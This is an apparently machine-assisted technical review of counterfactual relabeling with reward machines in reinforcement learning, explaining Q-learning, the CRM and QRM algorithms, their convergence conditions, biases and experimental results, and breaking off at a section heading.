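# Counterfactual Relabeling of Experience in Reinforcement Learning and Its Risks for Learned Task Structure

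## Learning a task that has stages

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Trials take a lot of time and resources, so researchers look for ways to teach the agent more than one thing from each. Counterfactual relabeling does this by changing the description of a past step, so that the agent learns from it as if it had been at a different stage of its task or pursuing a different goal.

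*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an agent that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Early in training, the agent enters the office without coffee and receives no reward. An ordinary learning algorithm learns from this that walking into the office is a poor way to get coffee. A relabeling algorithm learns this too, but it also learns about delivery from the same step, because the step would have finished the task and earned the reward if the agent had been carrying coffee. By the time the agent first finds the coffee machine, it has already had some practice at reaching the office.

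The extra lesson is sound only if the step would have had the same result if the agent had been carrying a cup. This is true in a simple simulated building where the floor is a grid and nothing the agent carries affects its movement. Elsewhere, it depends on how the environment works and what the algorithm learns from a step.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition kernel p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The kernel gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A transition is the record (s, a, r, s′) of one step of experience, and a trajectory is a sequence of transitions. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward may depend on the current state and action, but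 not on anything earlier.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent tries to learn a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every further step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favors the shorter route. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

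The Q-function puts a number on each choice. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next actions a′. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in every state. It does not know Q*, and it usually does not know p either, so it has to estimate the values from experience. Q-learning does so by nudging its estimate after each transition:

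Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r.

Murphy uses the example of a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, where only one exit gives a reward of 1. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. In the first episode, the agent moves around and eventually steps from the third square through the rewarded exit, so the value of that last step becomes 1. In the second episode, it moves from the middle square to the third. This step gives no reward, but its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1, so its value becomes 0.9. In the third episode, the value of the step from the first square to the middle one becomes 0.81, so the reward's effect on the estimates has spread back one square per episode.

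The algorithm computed the 0.9 from its own estimate for the next square rather than from a reward, a practice called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets an agent learn from single transitions without waiting for the episode to end, but it also spreads errors. If the 1 had been wrong, the 0.9 and the 0.81 would have been wrong too. In the same way, a bad relabeled transition can spoil estimates for states far from the transition itself.

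### Learning from old data

The target in Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the agent took a different one. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of one policy from data collected under another. The data may come from an earlier version of the policy, random exploration, or the logs of an unrelated system. The estimates converge to Q* if they are stored in a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the learning rate shrinks suitably, and every entry is visited infinitely often.

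Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by any policy, but the next states must follow the distribution p(s′ | s, a), because Q-learning replaces the sum in the Bellman equation with samples. Relabeling changes the state in a recorded transition but keeps the outcome. The altered record is therefore a valid sample only if the same outcome would have followed, with the same probability, from the altered state.

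Most modern agents keep their old transitions in a replay buffer, from which the algorithm samples at random. Murphy traces the idea to work by Lin in 1992. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used a replay buffer in an agent that learned to play video games with a neural network. The agent stored its most recent transitions and sampled them uniformly, so it could learn from each one many times, and the random order broke up the strong correlations between consecutive transitions. Because older versions of the network had chosen the stored actions, the agent needed an off-policy method, which is why it used Q-learning. Relabeling is easy to add to such an agent, because the algorithm can put altered copies of each transition in the same buffer.

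Neural networks add another risk because they share parameters across states, so an update for one state shifts the values of others. Murphy describes how combining such approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy data, known as the deadly triad, can make the value estimates diverge. In a classic seven-state example, the parameters grow without bound even though every reward is zero and the approximator can represent the correct value of zero for every state. Relabeling with a neural Q-function involves all three ingredients, so the agent can fail even when every relabeled transition is correct.

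Interest in reuse has since spread to the training of language models, where each rollout, a complete response or series of actions generated by the model, takes a lot of computation. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes a growing emphasis on replaying old experience for this reason. But Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that bootstrapping and several kinds of off-policy training were still largely unexplored for these models.

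Two sorts of error can affect a value estimate. Variance is scatter: different runs of luck give different estimates. Suppose an agent skips bootstrapping and simply averages the full returns it has observed. As Yang and colleagues note, a sampled return is unbiased but has high variance, because it adds up the luck of every step until the end. More data cures that. Bias, in the sense that matters for relabeling, is an error that more data of the same kind does not remove. (Statisticians use the word more broadly, and would also count the early errors of bootstrapping, which fade in a table under the conditions above.)

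For example, an agent carrying a full cup might spill it half the time on the last step into the office, while an empty-handed agent always gets in. With no discounting, the true value of that last step with coffee is 0.5. An algorithm that trains only on relabeled empty-handed steps will estimate it as 1, and training on more of these steps will only reinforce that estimate.

### When the reward depends on the past

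The coffee task, as it stands, does not fit a Markov decision process. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, set it on a 12 by 9 grid, with the agent's position as the state. In their example, the agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and walks down two squares to the office at (4, 4), where it receives a reward of 1. If it had skipped the coffee and walked straight down, it would have received nothing. Its last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), is the same in both cases, so no function of position and action can give the right reward for that move.

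A rule that assigns one fixed action to each square fails too, because the successful route passes through (4, 6) twice, and the agent has to go left the first time and down the second.

The remedy, which predates the coffee task, is to add the missing memory to the state. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, observed that a rich enough state space can always encode the relevant history but is often difficult to design by hand. In their method, the designer writes the reward in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and an algorithm builds an equivalent Markov decision process from those formulas.

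A reward machine does the same job with a finite-state machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes its role as keeping enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one. In the definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of task states, which record how far the task has come.
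- u₀ is the task state at the start.
- F is a set of terminal states, where the task is over.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current task state and the events that have just occurred, and returns the next task state.
- δᵣ is the reward function. In the general version it assigns to each task state a whole reward function over environment transitions. In the simple version, which is enough for coffee, it returns a number for each combination of task state and events.

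The events come from a labeling function L(s, a, s′), which takes a transition of the environment and returns the set of named events that occurred in it. The step left from (4, 6) to (3, 6) gets the label {coffee}, and a step onto empty floor gets the empty set. The machine reads only these labels, not the grid itself.

For the coffee task two task states and one terminal state suffice:

| Task state | Event | Next task state | Reward |
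|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | office | end | 1 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

On the successful route, the reward machine stays in u₀ until the agent reaches the coffee machine, then moves to u₁, remains there for two steps, and gives a reward at the office. On the direct route, it is still in u₀ when the office event occurs, so it gives no reward. The original example also has decorations on the floor. Stepping on one breaks it and ends the episode without reward, so each task state needs one more outgoing transition.

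A machine with finitely many states can represent sequences, loops, choices and prohibitions, but it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a square. Formally, it can distinguish only those histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish.

The agent now decides on the basis of the product state ⟨s, u⟩, the environment state and the task state taken together. Over product states the reward is Markovian again, and ordinary Q-learning applies, with values Q(s, u, a) in place of Q(s, a). The kernel of the enlarged process is

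p(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

as long as the task is still running. Chance enters only through the environment. Once the transition (s, a, s′) has happened, the labeling function and the machine fix the next task state.

Tracking both position and task state requires a larger table. The grid has 108 squares and four actions, so position alone needs 432 values and the product needs 864. An agent that learns the way to the office in task state u₀ has to learn it again in u₁, although the corridors are the same. Relabeling can avoid this repetition because u does not appear in p(s′ | s, a). The algorithm can take one real transition, work out which state the machine would have moved to and what reward it would have given from each task state the agent was not in, and use each result to make a counterfactual update.

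### Goals as an input

Some tasks have no stages, only a goal that changes from one episode to the next. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single value function that takes both a state and a goal as input, and showed that it could generalize to goals it had not seen in training. Adding actions gives the goal-conditioned value function Q(s, a, g), the expected return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches g and 0 otherwise. The goal is an extra input, like the task state u in Q(s, u, a), but it normally stays fixed for the whole episode, while the task state changes as events occur. Relabeling works here too. When a trajectory misses its intended goal, hindsight methods train on it as if the place where it ended up had been the goal.

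### What can go wrong

Whether the task has stages or goals, a first question is whether the value estimates are correct. The strongest guarantee is convergence to Q*, which requires unbiased samples from the transition kernel, including the relabeled ones, and a stable algorithm. When an estimate is wrong, the source of the error matters because more experience will reduce variance but not bias.

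Relabeling can also rest on false causal assumptions. Every relabeled step depends on an assumption about what would have happened if the task state or the goal had been different, and that assumption can be false even when the task has no effect on the environment. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, point out that when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, an experience may be possible in one task state and impossible in another, so that reusing it across the two introduces "an unwanted bias". False causal assumptions and wrong values often occur together. The agent with the spilling cup overestimates the value of its last step by a factor of two, although walking into the office is still its best action. But the deadly triad can ruin the values of an agent even when all its causal assumptions are correct.

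Designers write some reward machines by hand, and algorithms learn others. *RM-VLM* (2026) derives them from instructions in ordinary language. Each method can produce a specification error, a difference between the task as written down or learned and the task its designer intended. Parac and colleagues warn that real event detectors are rarely perfect, and that detection errors lead to learning incorrect machines. Relabeling makes specification errors harder to notice because the algorithm computes counterfactual rewards from the task description instead of observing them. If the machine gives a reward for reaching the mail room when the designer meant the office, every counterfactual update will be consistent with the machine's error, and the agent will learn the way to the mail room sooner.

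## Counterfactual updates with a hand-written reward machine: the office gridworld

The coffee task is a convenient place to watch relabeling at work, because the designer has written out the whole reward machine and the agent can consult it at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues call their method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. In code, it is Q-learning over product states with two extra lines. With a table of values, it runs as follows:

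1. Create an entry Q(s, u, a) for every environment state, task state and action. The starting values are arbitrary.
2. At the start of each episode, put the agent in its starting state and the machine in u₀.
3. Choose an action using the values for the current s and for the task state u that the machine is really in. Usually this is the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it is a random one.
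4. Carry out the action and observe the next state s′.
5. Compute the events L(s, a, s′), and from them the real next task state u′.
6. For every task state ū in U, apply the machine to the same events as if it had been in ū. This gives a next task state ū′ and a reward r̄, and so a complete transition from ⟨s, ū⟩ to ⟨s′, ū′⟩.
7. Make a Q-learning update with each of these transitions. The target is r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ū′, a′), or just r̄ if s′ or ū′ ends the episode.
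8. Move on to s′ and u′, and repeat from line 3 until the episode ends.

CRM differs from plain Q-learning in lines 6 and 7, since plain Q-learning would make only one update, for the real u. With a machine of ten task states, CRM makes one real update and nine counterfactual ones from a single environment step. Richer machines need more copies in line 6. In *About Time* (2025), for instance, the copies also cover different clock readings.

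### A step into the office without coffee

Take the grid of Parac and colleagues, with the coffee machine at (3, 6) and the office at (4, 4). Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, and let all values start at 0. The agent has no coffee and steps down from (4, 5) into the office. Some time later, still without coffee, it steps down from (4, 6) to (4, 5). CRM makes these updates:

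| Step | Value in u₀ (no coffee) | Value in u₁ (carrying coffee) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) down into the office | 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.5 · (1 − 0) = 0.5 |
| (4, 6) down to (4, 5) | 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0.5 − 0) = 0.225 |

The left column shows what plain Q-learning would have computed. In the right column, the reward of 1 comes from the machine's rule for u₁, and the 0.225 comes from bootstrapping on the 0.5. The agent has never held coffee, but it already has positive values for the last few steps to the office while carrying it.

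Suppose that these two numbers are the only nonzero entries when the agent first finds the coffee machine. The agent is at (3, 6) in u₁, where all four actions are still worth 0, so it has no basis for choosing among them. If it steps right to (4, 6), the value of that step becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.1. From there the highest-valued action is down, at 0.225, and then down again, at 0.5, which completes the delivery. A plain Q-learner with the same history would have only zeros for u₁ and would have to find the office again by chance, this time while holding the coffee.

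Each further entry into the office, with or without coffee, halves the remaining error in the value of the last step, so the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on towards the true value of 1. CRM also shares experience in the other direction, updating the u₀ entries for reaching the coffee machine when an agent that already has coffee passes it.

Some of the extra updates are useless. An agent that enters the office with coffee has finished the task, so it is never in the office in u₁. CRM still updates the values for that combination whenever an agent without coffee walks out of the office. In a table these updates do no harm, because no value that the agent needs bootstraps from a state it can never reach.

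### Why the estimates converge

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with a table of values converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Their one-sentence proof is that Watkins and Dayan's (1992) convergence proof for Q-learning applies directly, because every transition that CRM produces still follows the correct transition probability.

Q-learning needs next states sampled from the transition kernel of the product process, in which only the environment's transition is random. CRM uses the s′ observed after the agent took action a in s, which is a sample from p(s′ | s, a), and computes ū′ with the machine's transition function. The synthetic transition therefore has the same distribution as if the agent had actually been in ⟨s, ū⟩. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) state the premise explicitly in *Temporal-Causal Inference for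 Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*: the states of a reward machine do not affect the dynamics, so an observed transition is a valid sample for all of them.

The copies made from one step are not independent, since they share the same s′. If the agent gets lucky on a slippery floor, that luck affects the values for every task state. The errors of different entries are therefore correlated, but each entry still receives unbiased samples, and the luck averages out with more experience.

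It also matters that CRM makes its copies after every step, whatever the outcome. If a door stuck half the time and an algorithm made counterfactual updates only when the agent got through, the door would appear never to stick in the counterfactual task states. Corazza and colleagues use a variant that updates only some of the task states, but they choose which ones based only on the current task state, so the choice is fixed before the environment produces an outcome.

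Relabeling makes the condition on visits easier to meet. In plain Q-learning, the agent must visit each of the 864 entries for the coffee task infinitely often. Under CRM, each step updates the entries for both task states, so the agent only needs to keep trying each of the 432 combinations of square and action, regardless of its current task state.

The fixed learning rate of 0.5 works in the example above only because every move is deterministic. If a door stuck half the time, the estimates would never stop fluctuating.

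### The missing arrow

The same argument has a causal form. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment as a structural causal model, a collection of mechanisms that each determine one variable from its direct causes and from outside chance. A causal diagram has an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. For one step of the coffee task, the arrows are these:

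| Variable | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|
| action a | s, u, random exploration |
| next environment state s′ | s, a, chance |
| events | s, a, s′ |
| next task state u′ | u, events |
| reward | u, events |

There is no arrow from the task state u to the next environment state s′, and CRM depends on its absence.

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining. "What will happen if I brake hard?" belongs to doing, while "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" belongs to imagining because it concerns an alternative to what already happened. Questions about imagining are usually the hardest to answer, because the answer can depend on chance factors that nobody recorded, such as how wet the road was at that moment.

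CRM also evaluates an alternative past: if the agent walked into the office without coffee, CRM computes where the same step would have taken it had the machine been in u₁. No arrow leads from u to s′, so changing u while keeping s, a and the chance factors fixed leaves s′ unchanged, and the agent does not need to know what the chance factors were. The remaining arrows, from the events and u to the next task state and the reward, belong to a machine whose code the agent has, so the agent can compute the whole counterfactual exactly.

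The task state u affects where the agent goes because the agent uses it to choose actions. But Q-learning is off-policy, so it doesn't matter why the agent chose the action that CRM copies.

Learning correct values only requires p(s′ | s, a) to be the same in every task state. This condition is slightly weaker than what the missing arrow guarantees, which is that each individual outcome would have been the same. Suppose the sticking door has two separate mechanisms, one for people with full hands and one for people with empty hands, and each jams half the time, independently of the other. An empty-handed agent that got through might well have failed with a cup in its hand, so the counterfactual for that step could be wrong. The learned values would still be correct, because the door jams with the same probability in both cases.

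The agent from the previous section that spills its coffee half the time violates both conditions. A designer could fix this by recording the cup in the environment state s, so that the kernel again depends only on s and a. However, relabeling would then lose much of its benefit. A step taken with empty hands would start from a different environment state than the same step taken with a full cup, so its counterfactual copy would update the entry for an agent that is supposed to be delivering coffee but has none. The agent could learn the values for carrying a full cup only from steps taken while carrying one.

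Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) remark in *Do It for HER* that this kind of relabeling is always possible because the agent itself simulates the automaton. The agent can always compute ū′ and r̄, but whether the recorded s′ belongs with them depends on the environment, and the algorithm does not check this. Where the task state changes the dynamics, Corazza and colleagues restrict the updates to task states that share the same kernel.

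### Labels, machine and designer

CRM also relies on the event labels, which Toro Icarte and colleagues assume are perfect. A false "office" event would produce a false reward in the counterfactual update for u₁, even if the agent was empty-handed and the real reward was correctly zero.

A perfect detector can still cause wrong updates if the meaning of its events depends on the task state. The labeling function takes s, a and s′ but not u, so its events have to mean the same thing in every task state. "Office" meets this requirement, but "coffee delivered" does not if the detector works by looking for a cup on the desk. When an empty-handed agent walked in, the detector would correctly detect no delivery, the machine would give no counterfactual reward, and the update would lower the value of carrying coffee into the office. Plain Q-learning would not have this problem, because it uses each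 event only in the task state in which it occurred.

The theorem also guarantees an optimal policy only for the reward machine as written. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may fail to penalize some undesirable change in the environment, and that reward machines in general do not solve this problem.

### One value function or several

CRM has a predecessor. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines along with an algorithm called Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM. Instead of one function Q(s, u, a), QRM keeps a separate function Q_u(s, a) for each task state. In their running example, an agent learns three office tasks whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, so it keeps 13 value functions. After each step, it updates all of them:

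Q_u(s, a) ← Q_u(s, a) + α · [ r + γ max Q_u′(s′, a′) − Q_u(s, a) ]

Here r and u′ are the reward and the next task state that the machine gives for u. The maximum is taken over the function for u′, so value can propagate from one stage of the task back to the previous one. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove convergence by observing that each update is identical to a Q-learning update on the product process.

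CRM and QRM are the same algorithm when Q-values are stored in tables. CRM keeps a single table Q(s, u, a), and QRM keeps the same values in a separate table for each task state u. Every update changes the same entry by the same amount in both.

QRM and CRM differ when they use neural networks, because QRM trains one network per task state, while CRM trains a single network that receives the task state as part of its input. In the single network, an update for u₁ also shifts the values for u₀, which can help if the two task states call for similar behavior and hurt if they do not. Separate networks avoid that interference, though each still takes its targets from the others. Neither version keeps the convergence guarantee. The 2018 paper raises the possibility that training on experience from another task could destabilize a network, but reports no sign of this in the one continuous domain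 it covers.

Toro Icarte and colleagues later compared CRM and QRM directly in that domain and found that they performed about equally well. But to match QRM, CRM needed a network with three layers of 1,024 units, while each of QRM's networks had six layers of 64. CRM's network therefore had roughly a hundred times as many weights between its hidden layers as one of QRM's. CRM is much easier to implement, though, because the programmer only has to add the task state to each stored transition and put the extra copies in the replay buffer. QRM's inventors were also unsure how to combine it with methods for continuous actions.

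### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues used learning algorithms from the 1990s and 2010s, and their experiments are best read as evidence about relabeling under controlled conditions. They compared CRM with two alternatives, one of which was the same learner on the product states without relabeling.

The other was a hierarchical method, HRM, which divides the task into sub-policies, one for each move from one task state to another. In the coffee task, one sub-policy learns to get coffee and another learns to reach the office, each with a bonus for finishing its own part. A higher-level policy picks which one to run. HRM also relabels experience, updating every sub-policy after every step, but it doesn't pass value from one stage back to the one before. If there are two coffee machines, its coffee sub-policy goes to the nearest one, even when the other is on the way to the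 office.

In the office gridworld, the agent had to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, or patrol four marked locations, all without breaking a decoration. It switched to the next of these four tasks after every episode. The discount factor was 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, as in the example above, but all values started at 2, which is higher than the return from any task and so encourages exploration. Over 60 independent runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning. HRM was ahead at first but settled on routes that were longer than necessary.

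The experiments measured average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1. A policy that takes 104 steps when an optimal policy takes 100 scores 0.96. The same policy would have scored 0.66 on the discounted measure used in the 2018 paper, so the older results make the hierarchical methods look worse than they were.

The 2018 experiments had also trained only on several tasks at once, which led some readers to think the method worked only in that setting. The later experiments therefore included another 60 runs on a single task, delivering both coffee and mail. CRM still did best in the end, but its lead over Q-learning was smaller, as expected, because a step that is useless for one task is more likely to be useful when it can be relabeled for three others.

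In the Minecraft-like grid, the agent collected raw materials and made things from them. To make a bridge, for example, it had to get iron and wood, in either order, and then use a factory. There were ten tasks and ten random maps, with six runs on each map. The methods ranked the same as in the office, but the gap between the relabeling methods and plain Q-learning was much wider. Rewards were rarer, and Q-learning alone was unlikely to find them.

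**Water world** is a box of colored balls that drift and bounce. The agent must touch certain colors in a certain order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so all methods used double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks. On ten tasks and ten random maps, with two runs on each, CRM again performed best, while HRM again learned faster at first but finished with lower performance.

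In the last domain, HalfCheetah, the agent controlled a simulated running robot with six joints by choosing how much force to apply to each. The learner was DDPG, an off-policy method in which one network estimates values and another picks the actions. The robot had 1,000 time steps to run back and forth between two points. It received a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed 9 laps and HRM about 6, averaged over 20 runs.

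The difference came from the turns. CRM learned to brake before it reached a point, because its values for reaching A account for the run back to B. HRM's sub-policies did not account for the run back, so they reached the point at full speed and slid on for a few steps before they could turn around. Without relabeling, DDPG was still no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

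### A task where relabeling helped little

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed another task for the same robot to show the limits of CRM. The robot had to run to a distant point F, and the reward machine advanced through a chain of six states as the robot reached B, C, D, E and then F. The robot received the reward of 1,000 only at F. HRM solved the task reliably and reached F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM was unreliable overall, though it reached F in 120 steps in some runs.

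This is because CRM gains extra rewarded experience when the agent completes one stage of a task during another. In the lap task, a robot that is supposed to run to B may reach A instead, which earns a counterfactual reward for the stage in which A is the target. In the coffee task, the agent can walk into the office without coffee, which would be rewarded if it had coffee. But the points of the chain lie one after another along a track, so a robot can't reach F without first passing the others. Whenever a counterfactual copy would earn the 1,000, the real transition earns it too, and until then CRM only adds copies of unrewarded steps. HRM learns more easily because each of its sub-policies gets a bonus at its own point, and because running to the next point as fast as possible happens to be close to the best way to reach F.

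Olivieri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2026 with DDPG on a simulated car in a parking lot, over 20 runs per task. CRM worked well when the automaton became more complicated but helped little when the goal was hard to find. On the hardest parking task, only the combination of CRM and hindsight goals learned a successful policy.

### The price in computation

CRM saves steps in the environment and spends more computation on each of them. Toro Icarte and colleagues recorded these average running times:

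| Domain | No relabeling | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
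| HalfCheetah, chain | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

Computation increases steeply with several tasks because CRM copies each experience for every state of every machine, not just the current task's. With neural networks, a graphics processor can handle the copies in parallel, which explains why the overhead almost vanishes for a single task. If there are too many task states even for that, the 2018 paper suggests updating a random subset after each step. The samples stay unbiased because a random choice does not depend on the outcome.

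These computational demands also affect how to read the learning curves. In the neural experiments, CRM's training batches were larger in proportion to the number of task states, and in the water world so was its replay buffer. The curves compare methods after the same number of environment steps, but CRM did more learning per step. Some of its advantage might shrink if the baseline used the same computation to replay its own transitions. Extra computation cannot explain CRM's advantage on the lap task, though, where DDPG on its own found nothing to learn from.

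### The same relabeling with other learners

How much an agent gains from relabeled data depends on the learning algorithm. In 2023, Sun and Lespérance's *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains* paired CRM with newer methods on four HalfCheetah tasks and three tasks for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Each combination was run ten times.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for succeeding at the task, gave the best results. On the lap task, SAC with CRM matched the level of DDPG with CRM in 150,000 steps, up to 20 times faster. After two million steps, its average reward was about 30% higher, and in its best episodes it ran about 11 laps, three more than DDPG. DDPG's performance fluctuated less during learning. HRM did reasonably well on HalfCheetah and poorly on Ant, where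 the quickest way to finish one stage differed more from the best way to do the whole task. Sun and Lespérance also ran SAC and DDPG without counterfactual updates on two of the HalfCheetah tasks, and both did much worse.

TD3, a refinement of DDPG, could learn the easier tasks on its own but failed at them once CRM added its relabeled copies. TD3 keeps two value estimates and uses the lower one, and Sun and Lespérance suspect that this suppresses the high values of actions that advance the machine. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because their SAC agent also uses the lower of two estimates. They also point to the noise that TD3 adds to actions when it computes its targets. Whatever the cause, the relabeled transitions were as valid with TD3 as with SAC, because the task states had no more influence on the robot's movements.

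CRM did very poorly with PPO, an on-policy method, which learns only from actions that its current policy has chosen. Counterfactual transitions don't meet this condition, because the policy chose the action for the agent's actual task state and might have chosen a different one in another task state.

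## Relabeling when the task state includes a stack, a clock or several objectives

CRM can update every task state after each step because a reward machine has only a few of them. Some tasks need more memory, such as finding a treasure in a maze and then retracing the path to the exit. No finite reward machine can record paths of every length, so *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes the moves one by one on the way back, when the top entry is always the next move to undo.

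The task state now consists of a machine state and the contents of the stack. With four directions, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks of up to ten moves, and about 1.5 trillion of up to 20. No algorithm can update them all after every step, so the designer must choose which ones to imagine. This choice determines how long training takes, and a bad one can also bias the values.

### Stacks and counters

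One solution is to imagine only stacks that have already occurred in training. Varricchione and his co-authors later built a relabeling algorithm, CpRM, that keeps a list of these stacks and combines each with every machine state. It adds the current stack to the list before the agent acts, so the choice of copies does not depend on the outcome of the step and the samples stay unbiased.

In a task with eight deliveries on a 20 by 20 grid, a Q-learning agent that could see the whole stack learned the task only with CpRM. In the treasure maze, CpRM made so many copies that training ran out of time on the 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 grids. An agent without relabeling solved both sizes when it could see only the top entry of the stack, which is all it needs to find its way back.

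Most of the copies in the maze would have been useless anyway. If the agent always starts from the same square and its moves have predictable results, the list of moves so far determines where it is, so a copy that combines the current square with the path to a different square describes a situation that cannot occur.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses counters instead of a stack. In one of its tasks, an agent collects a random number of letters from the mail room, makes one coffee for each, and delivers everything. The automaton for this task has two counters and three machine states. After each step, the algorithm makes an update for every combination of machine state and counter values, up to a bound on each counter. The bound is the maximum episode length times the largest amount a counter can increase in one step. With episodes of 100 steps and increases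 of one, this task requires roughly 30,000 updates per step. To reduce the number, Bester and colleagues suggest storing the counter values that have occurred and using only those.

Their agent learned the mail task faster than CRM, but this is weak evidence about relabeling because CRM relabels too. The difference is that CRM's reward machine needs a separate state for every count. In a better test, the agent has to visit a letter A until it turns into a B, and then visit a C as many times as it saw the A. Varricchione and colleagues found that the counting automaton with relabeling was among the best methods on this task, while the same automaton with plain Q-learning improved only towards the end of training.

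Bester and colleagues prove convergence assuming that the next environment state does not depend on the counter. Their version of the letter task does not fully satisfy this assumption, because the environment sets in advance how many times the agent will see the A, and the agent cannot observe this number. If the number is equally likely to be any integer from one to five, the A has changed with probability 1/5 after one visit and with certainty after five. A visit recorded at one count is therefore a biased sample for another count. The harm is probably small, since going back to the A is the right choice at every count until it changes. In the version used by Varricchione and colleagues, the A changes with probability 1/2 after each visit, so the bias disappears for all counts above zero.

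### Clocks and delays

*About Time* introduces timed reward machines, which add clocks for tasks with deadlines or minimum waiting times. In one example, a taxi must pick up its passenger within 14 time units. The agent chooses its next action and how long to wait, and the clock readings become part of the task state. Clocks that count in whole units have finitely many relevant readings, because all readings above the largest number in the task's timing conditions are equivalent. For continuous time, the algorithm groups readings that satisfy the same conditions.

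The relabeling algorithm generates hypothetical clock readings close to the real one, typically less than five units away, and combines them with delays that would satisfy one of the machine's timing conditions. It keeps the 15 resulting copies with the highest rewards.

*About Time* tests this rule in two standard environments. In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger, visits a green location and drives to the destination, all under time constraints. In Frozen Lake, it has to reach three goals in order while moving slowly across a grid with ten holes, where each move succeeds with probability 0.8. The copies varied only the clock readings and delays, not the machine state, so the experiment isolates the effect of the timing alternatives. Averaged over ten runs, adding the copies led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes in both environments, with whole-number clocks and with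 continuous time.

CRM never changes the agent's action, but imagining a different delay does. The relabeled experience is valid only if the environment stays the same while the agent waits. This holds in Taxi and Frozen Lake, where nothing else moves. In real traffic, a taxi that waited ten seconds longer might find the road blocked, so the recorded next state would be wrong for the longer delay.

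Keeping only the copies with the highest rewards can also cause bias, in the same way as updating only when a sticking door lets the agent through. If a copy of a risky move makes the top 15 only when the move succeeds, the move will appear never to fail. Timed reward machines allow rewards to depend on where the agent lands, so this can happen in principle, though it is unclear how much it affected the experiments. The convergence theorem in *About Time* covers Q-learning on the product states, and the relabeling is a heuristic added to that algorithm.

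### Tasks without an end

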